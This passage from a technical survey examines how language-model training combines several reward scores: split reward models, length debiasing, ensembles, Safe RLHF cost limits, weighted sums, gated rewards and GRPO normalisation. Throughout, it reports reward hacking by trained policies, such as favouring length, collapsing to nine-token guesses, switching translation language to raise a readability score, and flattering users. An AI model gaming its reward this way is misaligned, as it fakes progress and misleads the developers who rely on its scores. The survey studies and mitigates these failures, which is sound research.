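| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM gained most on reasoning and hard chat, and lost a little on ordinary chat. But it also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, so splitting the score can't explain all of the gains. Wang, Xiong and colleagues would have had to train a single-score model on the same additional data to isolate the effect of splitting.

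Nvidia's results suggest that data quality can matter far more than the number of scores. HelpSteer2 and its predecessor use the same five attributes, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8 on RewardBench's four main categories when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 when trained on the older dataset. The older dataset had one annotator per answer instead of at least three, and all its answers came from one weaker model.

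These scores date from 2024, and more recent work has looked inside the models. *reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with a single-score model from Skywork on up to 200 pairs of answers for each of several qualities. It measures how far through the network the difference in score between two answers reaches half its final size. In the Skywork model this happened about 90% of the way through, whatever the quality. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the separate ratings and prompt-dependent weights. However, ArmoRM's main layers came from a single-score model and stayed frozen, so splitting the score can only have changed how the final layers use their output. The two models were also trained differently, and the comparison doesn't measure which one judges better.

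### Taking length out of the score

RewardBench can't show whether a policy will game the score once it trains against it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ODIN*, using length as the quality to separate. Their reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict people's choices, while an extra penalty pushes them apart:

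penalty = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The penalty is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same features of the text. The developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score. This method doesn't require human ratings of verbosity, because a program can count tokens.

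On a test set of human preferences, the rank correlation between score and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so ignoring length could have lowered accuracy much more. The improvement is less complete when the pairs are separated by length.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
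| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still does worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. These pairs may be harder, or the model may respond to something that tends to accompany length, such as detail or formatting. A correlation of zero between length and score over the whole dataset doesn't rule out scoring the longer answer higher within a pair.

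Chen, Zhu and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4 judged the answers, and because it also favours longer answers, the researchers compared policies whose answers were about equally long. At almost every length, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary-model policies were tuned more and could use a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers also preferred ODIN's, by a wider margin when the answers were longer. These results are direct but small-scale evidence that splitting a preference score can reduce one kind of gaming.

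The method needs a label for whatever it removes. Length is easy to count, but there is no similar count for flattery or an unjustified air of authority. Chen, Zhu and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

### Ensembles share their members' errors

A *reward-model ensemble* also produces several scores for each answer, but every member estimates the same thing. Developers typically train the members on the same preferences from different random starting points. They average the scores, take the lowest, or lower the average when the members disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

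Averaging scores across an ensemble doesn't remove an error that all its members share. With four members, averaging halves the typical size of their individual errors if these are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. If every member overrates padded answers by 0.5, so does the average. Choudhury's agents in the household game exploited a shared error of this kind, because the scores of all the process reward models rose together.

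In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied a reward model's layers into eight parts, trained them on preferences, merged them again, and compared the result with ensembles. Their single 1.1-billion-parameter reward model matched people's choices of the more helpful answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. Averaging four such models raised this to 55.0%, and the merged model reached 57.6%. When a policy was trained against the single model, its quality, as scored by a larger reward model, rose early and then collapsed. The merged model generally did better than the ensembles, but the policy's quality still declined after its peak. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so this test could not reveal errors in the data. The eight parts don't represent named qualities, so the merged model still gives one score for overall preference.

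An ensemble can indicate that an answer is hard to judge, whereas separate quality scores can show that it is accurate but unsafe. These scores can still share errors. All 19 of ArmoRM's ratings come from the same frozen layers, and most rose with verbosity until the developers corrected them.

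## Turning several scores into one training signal

Each training update moves a policy's parameters in one direction. If one direction makes answers more helpful and another makes them safer, the update must favour one or compromise between them. Someone therefore has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another, even if they only accept a default formula for combining the scores. Most of the evidence on these formulas comes from open-ended conversation judged by people or other models.

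### What a weighted sum can miss

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*. If a policy is on the front, a developer can improve it on one quality only by making it worse on another. The developer can rule out every policy that is not on the front, but still has to choose among those that are.

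The usual way to choose is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose there are three candidate policies, and every answer from a given policy gets the same two scores. The last three columns give the weighted sum for different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 30% / 70% | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% |
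|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights will make B score highest, because either A or C always scores at least 5. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe this as a general limit of weighted sums, which cannot favour a policy on a part of the front that curves inward.

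This matters less if only average scores count, because a policy that answers like A half the time and like C the other half averages 5 on both qualities, which beats B. But each of its answers is either barely harmless or barely helpful, so the weighted sum is a poor rule mainly when each answer has to be acceptable on every quality.

A weighted sum remains common because it is simple and sometimes does what the developer wants. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on agents that search for information, adds 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress to a score for the final answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a completely correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. When answer scores are closer, the worse answer can still outrank the better one. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search totals 0.85 and outranks an answer that scores 0.8 after a useless search.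 To choose the weight, the researchers applied several values to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each value reversed the original ranking.

### Setting a limit on harm

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a training method around such a limit in *Safe RLHF*. Their experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca, are now dated, but they remain the main test of separating helpfulness from harmlessness at every stage, from the labels to the trained policy.

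Annotators first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, one answer might be a refusal and another a complete, well-organised reply. An annotator can rank the full reply higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness, without having to decide which quality matters more.

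The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons trained a *cost model*, which scores an answer higher the more harmful it is. A limit on cost needs a fixed zero, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one, because only the gaps between them matter. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe marks, so that harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below.

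They wanted every answer to stay within the limit, but this is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The policy trains on

(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a weight that changes during training:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost − limit)

The constant α controls how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If the average cost is −1, the policy is over the limit by 2, and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −4, λ falls to about 0.96. Training therefore puts more weight on reducing harm while the average cost is above the limit, and less once it is below.

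Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the current model. They lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third.

On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

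These figures measure the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data and a search for harmful prompts. Two further comparisons come closer to testing the effect of separating helpfulness from safety. In the first, annotators gave a single overall preference between the answers from round one. They agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for separate helpfulness judgments and 66.53% for safety. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. This is good evidence for separate labels, although Safe RLHF also learned from the safe and unsafe marks.

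In the second comparison, Dai and colleagues replaced the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

That result is a little surprising. If training with a KL penalty found the best possible policy, limiting the average cost would lead to the same policy as fixing the weight at the value where the multiplier settles. The moving multiplier must have helped either by finding a good weight that the seven trials missed or by changing the weight at the right times during imperfect training. It does not make possible a kind of trade-off that weighted sums rule out.

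### Limits on averages and stronger guarantees

A limit on average cost can hide rare but serious harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −3.76, which satisfies a limit of −3. The trained model may also exceed the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and requires the constraint to hold with high probability. Such a guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so it can't rule out harm that the cost model fails to detect.

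Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reduces both by adapting the method to train the policy directly on comparisons. The developer still sets the trade-off through the limit, since a looser limit leaves the policy freer to pursue helpfulness but allows more harm.

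*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new algorithm with Safe RLHF's original objective and its released reward and cost models.

With more than two qualities, a developer can maximise one and set a minimum for each of the others, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes. Each minimum gets its own multiplier.

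### Stopping each score before it misleads

Constraints can also limit overoptimisation, the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a score's *proxy point* as the value beyond which raising the score makes answers worse. They train the policy to reach each score's proxy point and go no further.

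Stopping training early cannot do this for several scores at once, because they may reach their proxy points at different times. Fixed weights are also a problem, because the best weights depend on how long training will last. Moskovitz and colleagues instead give each score a multiplier, which training adjusts according to how far the score is from its target. If the score must equal its target, the multiplier can turn negative when the score overshoots, and training then pushes the score back down.

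They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday dialogues. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and variety as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell.

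The two scores were correlated, which changed where the policy should stop. The researchers fitted a surface to the results, with true quality as the height and the two scores as the coordinates. The surface did not peak at the proxy points they had found for each score separately. A developer who tunes the target for each score on its own may therefore set both wrongly.

Finding the peak this way takes several training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the targets during a single run. They report that constrained training improved their measure of true quality. Both methods must measure true quality repeatedly, which is a drawback because in preference training that means asking people. The targets might also shift when the model or the prompts change. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used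 the method with a learned reward model, but it also located the proxy point by checking answers against a gold model.

### Requiring an answer to be good in every respect

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a rule that rewards answers for being good on all qualities together. They call an answer good on quality i if a person would prefer it to a reference answer on that quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is sigmoid(r_i − ref_i), where ref_i is the reference answer's score. The combined score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

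score = Σ_i log sigmoid(r_i − ref_i)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them. In the researchers' example, summing the raw scores gives two different answers the same total.

| Answer | Good on first quality | Good on second quality | Sum of raw scores above reference | Good on both |
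|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The rule also selects policy B from the earlier example. With a reference score of 4 on each quality, B's answers have a 25% probability of being good on both, compared with about 5% for A's and C's. Alternating between A and C doesn't help, because the rule scores each answer separately.

The logarithm also reduces the incentive to raise a score that is already high. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At the KL penalty used in the paper's example, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller factor makes sense because a reward model can hardly tell two such answers apart.

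The developer still has to choose the reference scores, which set the balance between objectives as weights would. A low helpfulness reference is easy to exceed, so training soon shifts toward improving harmlessness. For their combined training run, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at an estimated 75th percentile of the scores for the untrained policy's answers.

They tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. An answer succeeded if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the untrained policy's median on both qualities. The rule beat the best of nine weighted sums. When the policy had changed only a little, the gain probably came from requiring both qualities, because reward hacking was still rare. After larger changes, the policies trained on weighted sums got worse and the gap widened. In separate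 tests with one quality at a time, the transformation reduced two known forms of reward hacking, writing everything as a list and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the training scores, so this test could miss errors they share. The independence assumption can also fail. If a general impression of an answer decides both judgments, an answer that is good on each quality 90% of the time is also good on both 90% of the time, but the rule underestimates this as 81%. Adding a second score that measures nearly the same quality would then count it twice.

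### Choosing the trade-off after training

The rules above fix the trade-off before or during training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone it. They make several copies of one model, train each copy on a different score, and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁ × θ₁ + λ₂ × θ₂ + …, where the λs are not negative and add up to 1

Here θ₁ stands for all the parameters of the first copy, and λ₁ is its share of the mixture. A developer can try many mixtures without further training, but would have to train a new policy for every set of weights to cover the same range with weighted sums.

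Averaging the parameters of two neural networks works here because both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, so the mixture behaves roughly as if it averaged the copies' predictions. Rame and colleagues checked that a mixture's scores were at least as high as the corresponding average of the copies' scores. For example, if one copy scores 10 and 2 on two qualities and the other scores 4 and 8, an equal mixture should score at least 7 and 5.

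The language experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with one score for a summary's completeness and another for its factual accuracy. They compared the mixtures with policies trained on weighted sums, the usual method, by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The mixtures were somewhat worse on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186), so they came close to the usual method with only two training runs.

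However, these tests scored the mixtures with the reward models used in training, so they could not reveal reward hacking. Training each copy on a single score may even make hacking more likely, since nothing in that copy's reward protects the other qualities. Rame and colleagues also prove that, if the mixtures are Pareto-optimal, one of them is the best choice for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the scores. The proof doesn't cover other preferences, but in one image-captioning experiment, mixtures also did well on measures that are not weighted sums of the training scores.

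### Whether one number is enough

All these rules, even the mixtures, train a policy on one number at a time. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed much more broadly in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In their example, an agent that receives a point for every round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, and found a company. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of goals and different attitudes to risk, and that a general method for maximising it would also solve these special cases.

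Vamplew and colleagues object that the single number is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They make four main arguments:

- A weighted sum can miss good compromises, and no single number can represent some priorities at all.
- An agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt quickly when the goals change in importance.
- Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance varies with their condition.
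- Maximising one simple reward without limit is dangerous, since the pebble collector could treat everything else as a means to more pebbles.

The first argument is weaker than it looks for preference training. No weighted sum selects policy B, but the conjunction rule does, and it still produces one number. A single number can't represent a strict priority between two continuous qualities, under which even the smallest loss of safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness. But if answers are either safe or unsafe and helpfulness has a maximum, a large enough penalty for unsafe answers has the same effect as a strict priority.

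The argument from animals doesn't settle the matter either. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced creatures with many drives, so one objective can give rise to several. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might develop its own internal rewards in the same way, but think it more practical to design them explicitly. Their best argument is that even if a suitable single number exists, designers are unlikely to get it right at the first attempt and will need to see what is wrong with it.

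### What separate scores add

Even if a policy trains on a single total, separate scores show which quality is falling, much as Sparrow's rule-by-rule judgments showed where its training had failed. Safe RLHF's multiplier is another sign, because it keeps rising while the policy exceeds its limit.

Vamplew and colleagues propose reviewing a system regularly and choosing the repair according to the fault. If the trade-off is wrong, the developer can select another already trained policy. If a score is inaccurate, it needs more training, and if a quality is missing, the developer must add it. They also want the system to defer to people when it faces a new trade-off. One of their examples is an automated factory where a parrot gets loose and the system has to weigh the animal's safety against production.

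Separate scores also let people other than the engineers set the priorities. Engineers are seldom experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how an organisation uses the system. A hospital and a games company could start from the same scores and set different limits on harm without collecting new preference labels. Changing the limit in Safe RLHF still requires another training run, whereas mixing trained copies in new proportions requires only a calculation.

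The scores are less trustworthy after training, because the policy may have learned to raise each one without improving the quality it measures. A developer who relies on them to monitor the policy therefore also needs judgments that were not used in training, such as new human ratings of each quality.

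## When combining the scores defeats the main objective

Combining several accurate scores can still produce a bad training target. Correctness is usually harder to achieve than brevity or tidiness, so a policy rewarded for all three may raise its total score fastest by producing shorter, tidier answers while becoming less correct. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because each score already measures what it should. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and little of it concerns open-ended answers, apart from one case involving a deployed system.

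### Different answers with the same total

Suppose a mathematics answer earns one point for a correct result, one for the required format and one for staying within a length limit. A correct answer that breaks the format and length rules scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that has the right format but runs too long. Training on the total score can't distinguish the two. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *profile aliasing*, where a profile is an answer's list of separate scores. Training even rewards a wrong answer that follows both rules, which scores 2, more than a correct answer that breaks them.

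The points for format and length are also easier to get, so they tend to rise first. When most of the answers in a group are short, well-formatted and wrong, GRPO has few correct ones to compare them with, and training can hardly reinforce correctness any more. In one of Yuan's runs with equal weights, the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090 between updates 35 and 40, but the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, which would have looked like progress to a developer watching only the total. Format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

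### Weights that follow the lagging score

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. Each score gets a priority, which in the mathematics experiments was

priority = log(1 + e^(5 × shortfall)) × (1 + spread / average) × log(1 + e^(−5 × progress))

The shortfall is how far the score's average falls below the mean of all the scores' averages. The spread is the score's standard deviation, and progress is its latest change. A score that is low, erratic or stagnant therefore gets a higher priority. The method then scales the priorities into weights that average 1.

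Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 90% meet the format requirement, 90% meet the length requirement, and these rates have not changed recently. The weights are then about 2.60 for correctness and 0.20 each for format and length. A wrong answer that meets both the format and length requirements scores 0.40, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 2.60.

The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three sets of competition problems. It includes an older method that gives more weight to whichever score has recently improved most.

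| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More for improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Accuracy fell 18 points with fixed weights and rose 5 with adaptive weights. But the mean of the three criteria, which equal weighting is meant to maximize, was higher with fixed weights. Adaptive weights are therefore a remedy only if accuracy matters most, and the method doesn't encode that priority. It gives more weight to whichever criterion lags, which happened to be accuracy here but would be format on a task where format lagged.

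A developer can prioritize accuracy by giving it twice the weight of each of the other two scores. With fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, accuracy reached only 45.9%. Under these weights, a correct answer that breaks both rules still ties with a wrong answer that follows both, at 1.5 each. Combining the same preference with adaptive weights gave 60.2% accuracy, no better than adaptive weights alone.

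Yuan and colleagues report single training runs, so small differences mean little. The damage also varied between models. Fixed weights raised the accuracy of a weaker 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%.

Outside mathematics, models were trained to answer questions from supplied passages and scored on correctness and citations. When the two scores were combined with fixed weights, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's citation score rose from 46.8 to 81.0, but its correctness rose only from 33.7 to 37.4. One answer cited the passage that named the right person, Rob Davies, but described a government department and never gave his name. Adaptive weights raised correctness to 65.7 and the citation score to 85.4.

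On open-ended prompts, the scores were ArmoRM's ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Adaptive weights raised the Qwen model's mean rating only from 78.9 to 79.5. These ratings mostly rise and fall together, so there was little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also rated the responses in the evaluation, so the test would not have shown whether the model had learned to exploit those ratings.

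### Why the easier objective wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) ask whether such failures come from a poor choice of weights or from treating the scores alike. They analyse a policy with two useful actions and a third that earns nothing. Each action gets a score of 0 or 1 on the main objective, such as correctness, and another score of 0 or 1 on a secondary objective, such as brevity.

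Two numbers describe the task. *Compatibility* is the chance that an answer satisfies both objectives at once, and the *primary success rate* is the chance that an honest attempt at the main objective succeeds when it doesn't satisfy both. The easy action always earns the secondary point. With a compatibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9, the average totals are:

- **easy action:** 0.1 for the main objective + 1 for the secondary = 1.10
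- **intended action:** (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) for the main objective + 0.1 for the secondary = 1.01

The intended action achieves the main objective 91% of the time and the easy objective only 10% of the time, yet the easy action has the higher total score. It leads by (1 − compatibility) × (1 − success rate), or 0.09 here, because the intended action sometimes fails while the easy action always achieves the easy objective. If the easy action failed equally often, the totals would be the same.

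Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then makes the probability of the easy action approach 1, whatever the starting policy. The theorem covers every *symmetric* rule, meaning one whose result stays the same when the two scores are swapped, provided that the rule gives a higher reward for one success than for none and never gives a lower reward for two than for one. In their worked example, the policy starts with a 45% chance of the intended action and a 5% chance of the easy one. Training at first makes the intended action more likely, then gradually replaces it with the easy one.

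The proof simplifies training a good deal. It assumes a single prompt and no KL penalty, lets the policy adjust the probability of each action directly, and replaces random samples with their average effect. It also describes only the eventual outcome, which can take many updates to reach. The worked example takes about 10,000 updates before the easy action reaches 99%, and a case with different settings takes a million. The theorem therefore shows which way training pushes the policy, but it doesn't show whether a given run will last long enough to fail.

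Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If correctness and brevity are equally valuable, the easy action, at 1.10, is better than the intended one, at 1.01. If correctness accounts for 90% of the value, the easy action is worth 0.19 and the intended one 0.83.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

Giving the secondary score less weight can correct the ranking. At half weight, the easy action averages 0.60 and the intended one 0.96, so the intended action ranks higher. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the change. Hard problems produce many groups in which no answer is correct but some are short. If two of the eight answers in such a group are short, they get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether brevity is worth a full point or a hundredth of one.

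Li and colleagues deliberately planted a grading flaw by adding a secondary score that rewarded negative final answers, using a 90/10 weighting. With this weighting, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept solving problems, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time.

### Paying for the secondary score only after the main one

Their alternative is to withhold credit for the secondary score until the answer meets the main objective:

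reward = main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. In the example above, the easy action now averages 0.10 and the intended one averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges on the intended action for any positive λ, as long as honest attempts sometimes succeed. VeriGate similarly prioritizes an answer check over step scores.

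To test the rule, they trained models on hard mathematics problems, with correctness as the main score and a secondary score for using fewer than 200 tokens. In a separate setting, the secondary score was the planted reward for negative answers. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4, the share of new problems it solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4, with brevity | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4, with negative answers |
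|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum of both scores | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Secondary score only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the summed reward, the model stopped reasoning and wrote a nine-token template containing a guess. Its score of 0.220 is still above the untrained model's, but the untrained model averaged 497 tokens under a 512-token cap, which probably cut off many of its answers. Compared with training on correctness alone, which is the fairer baseline, the gated reward lowered pass@4 by about 5 points and shortened the answers by 44%.

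The lower-of-two rule, which rewards only answers that meet both objectives, was not enough. A bare guess was right about a fifth of the time and then received full credit, while a long correct solution received none. The gated reward avoids this by still giving some reward to correct answers that miss the other objective.

A version with a constraint on brevity failed in a different way. It stopped rewarding brevity soon after short answers became common enough, then trained on correctness alone. The model was still giving nine-token guesses at the end of training, which is good evidence for the lock-in that Yuan and colleagues describe.

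The failure can also come late in training. For most of its training, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum of rewards for correctness and negative answers kept up with one trained on correctness alone, so a developer testing it halfway through would have found nothing wrong. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the other model.

The pattern was the same in programming. In one setting, programs earned a secondary point for running in under 60 milliseconds. The 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@4 of 0.593 when it was trained on correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gated reward.

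The gated reward can still reduce accuracy noticeably. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, two Llama models trained with it reached accuracies of 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 for both when trained on correctness alone. The constrained version stayed above 0.6 on both, so gating had no large advantage over it in this case. Like a plain answer check, gating also provides GRPO no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

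### Choosing which score comes first

Li and colleagues propose an automatic test for choosing the main score. They train a separate copy of the model on each score alone for 300 updates, then measure how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL divergence per token on text that the trained copy writes. The score whose copy moved least becomes the main one. The idea is that the original model almost never uses a shortcut such as answering every problem with the same negative number, so a copy that adopts one moves a long way.

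The test selected correctness every time. On the Qwen models, the copies trained on a secondary score moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. The narrowest margin, on the 4-billion-parameter model, was not very secure, because the correctness-trained copies moved by 0.52 in one mathematics setting and 1.01 in the other, while the copy trained on negative answers moved by 1.46.

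The choice could fail if the original model already tends towards the shortcut. In Li's three-action model, a copy that always takes one action has moved by −log(p), where p is how often the original model took that action. If the original took the easy action 30% of the time and the intended one 10%, the distances would be 1.2 and 2.3, and the test would select the easy objective. A model that already flatters its users could likewise score well on agreeableness with very little movement. Li and colleagues assume that at least one score has no unlikely shortcut, and they acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the real goal.

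Correctness was obviously the main objective in the experiments, so no test was needed to identify it. Choosing the main objective automatically would be more useful for open-ended answers, where people may disagree about whether accuracy, kindness or brevity comes first. The experiments didn't include such answers, and the method doesn't handle several main objectives at once.

### Putting the scores on the same scale

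Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already found another fault in the way GRPO combines scores. In *MO-GRPO*, they show that the score that varies most dominates the sum. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of only 0.20 with the steadier score and 0.98 with the more variable one. MO-GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by that score's own standard deviation before adding the results, which makes both correlations 0.71.

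The MO-GRPO paper's clearest evidence comes from translation into Chinese, with separate automatic scores for accuracy and readability. After ordinary GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 68.7% of its translations in something other than Chinese, because this improved the readability score. The untrained model did so 14.7% of the time, and a model trained with MO-GRPO did so 5.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the ordinary GRPO model's.

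Fixing the faulty score worked nearly as well. With a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text added to the readability score, ordinary GRPO produced such text only 1.2% of the time and won 71.5% of its comparisons.

The result on general instructions is harder to interpret. Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference reward model with a score for matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO barely changed the average score on either objective. They consider this the right outcome when two objectives conflict, but it could equally mean that the model learned very little.

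*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault. Suppose a group has two answers, each with two scores of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation) whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better answer has met both objectives. GDPO normalises each score before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch, so that using more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

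GDPO gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 32.8% over five runs on a task that required calls to software tools, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. The rate of correctly formatted calls was also higher, at 80.7% compared with 76.3%. These gains are modest but fairly well supported.

Normalising each score before adding them fixes differences in scale and preserves distinctions that a plain sum would lose. It doesn't make one objective more important than another, and it can even favour the easier one. Suppose six of eight answers are correct but long, one is wrong and long, and one is wrong but short. A plain sum gives the short answer and each correct answer the same advantage, 0.38. MO-GRPO gives the short answer 0.91 and each correct answer only 0.20. Because only one answer is short, brevity has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that answer a large normalised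 score for brevity.

Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantages don't depend on the total score alone. In numerical calculations for their simplified model, starting from the same point, MO-GRPO converged on the easy action at a compatibility of 0.1 but kept to the intended one at 0.2. A short answer stands out less when correct answers are also short more often. In training, MO-GRPO did no better than summing the scores. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity score and 0.021 with the reward for negative answers.

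They did not test GDPO, but Yuan and colleagues did. With fixed weights, GDPO reduced accuracy from 55.9% before training to 52.5%, whereas ordinary GRPO reduced it to 37.5%. GDPO's normalisation therefore prevented most of the loss in that experiment.

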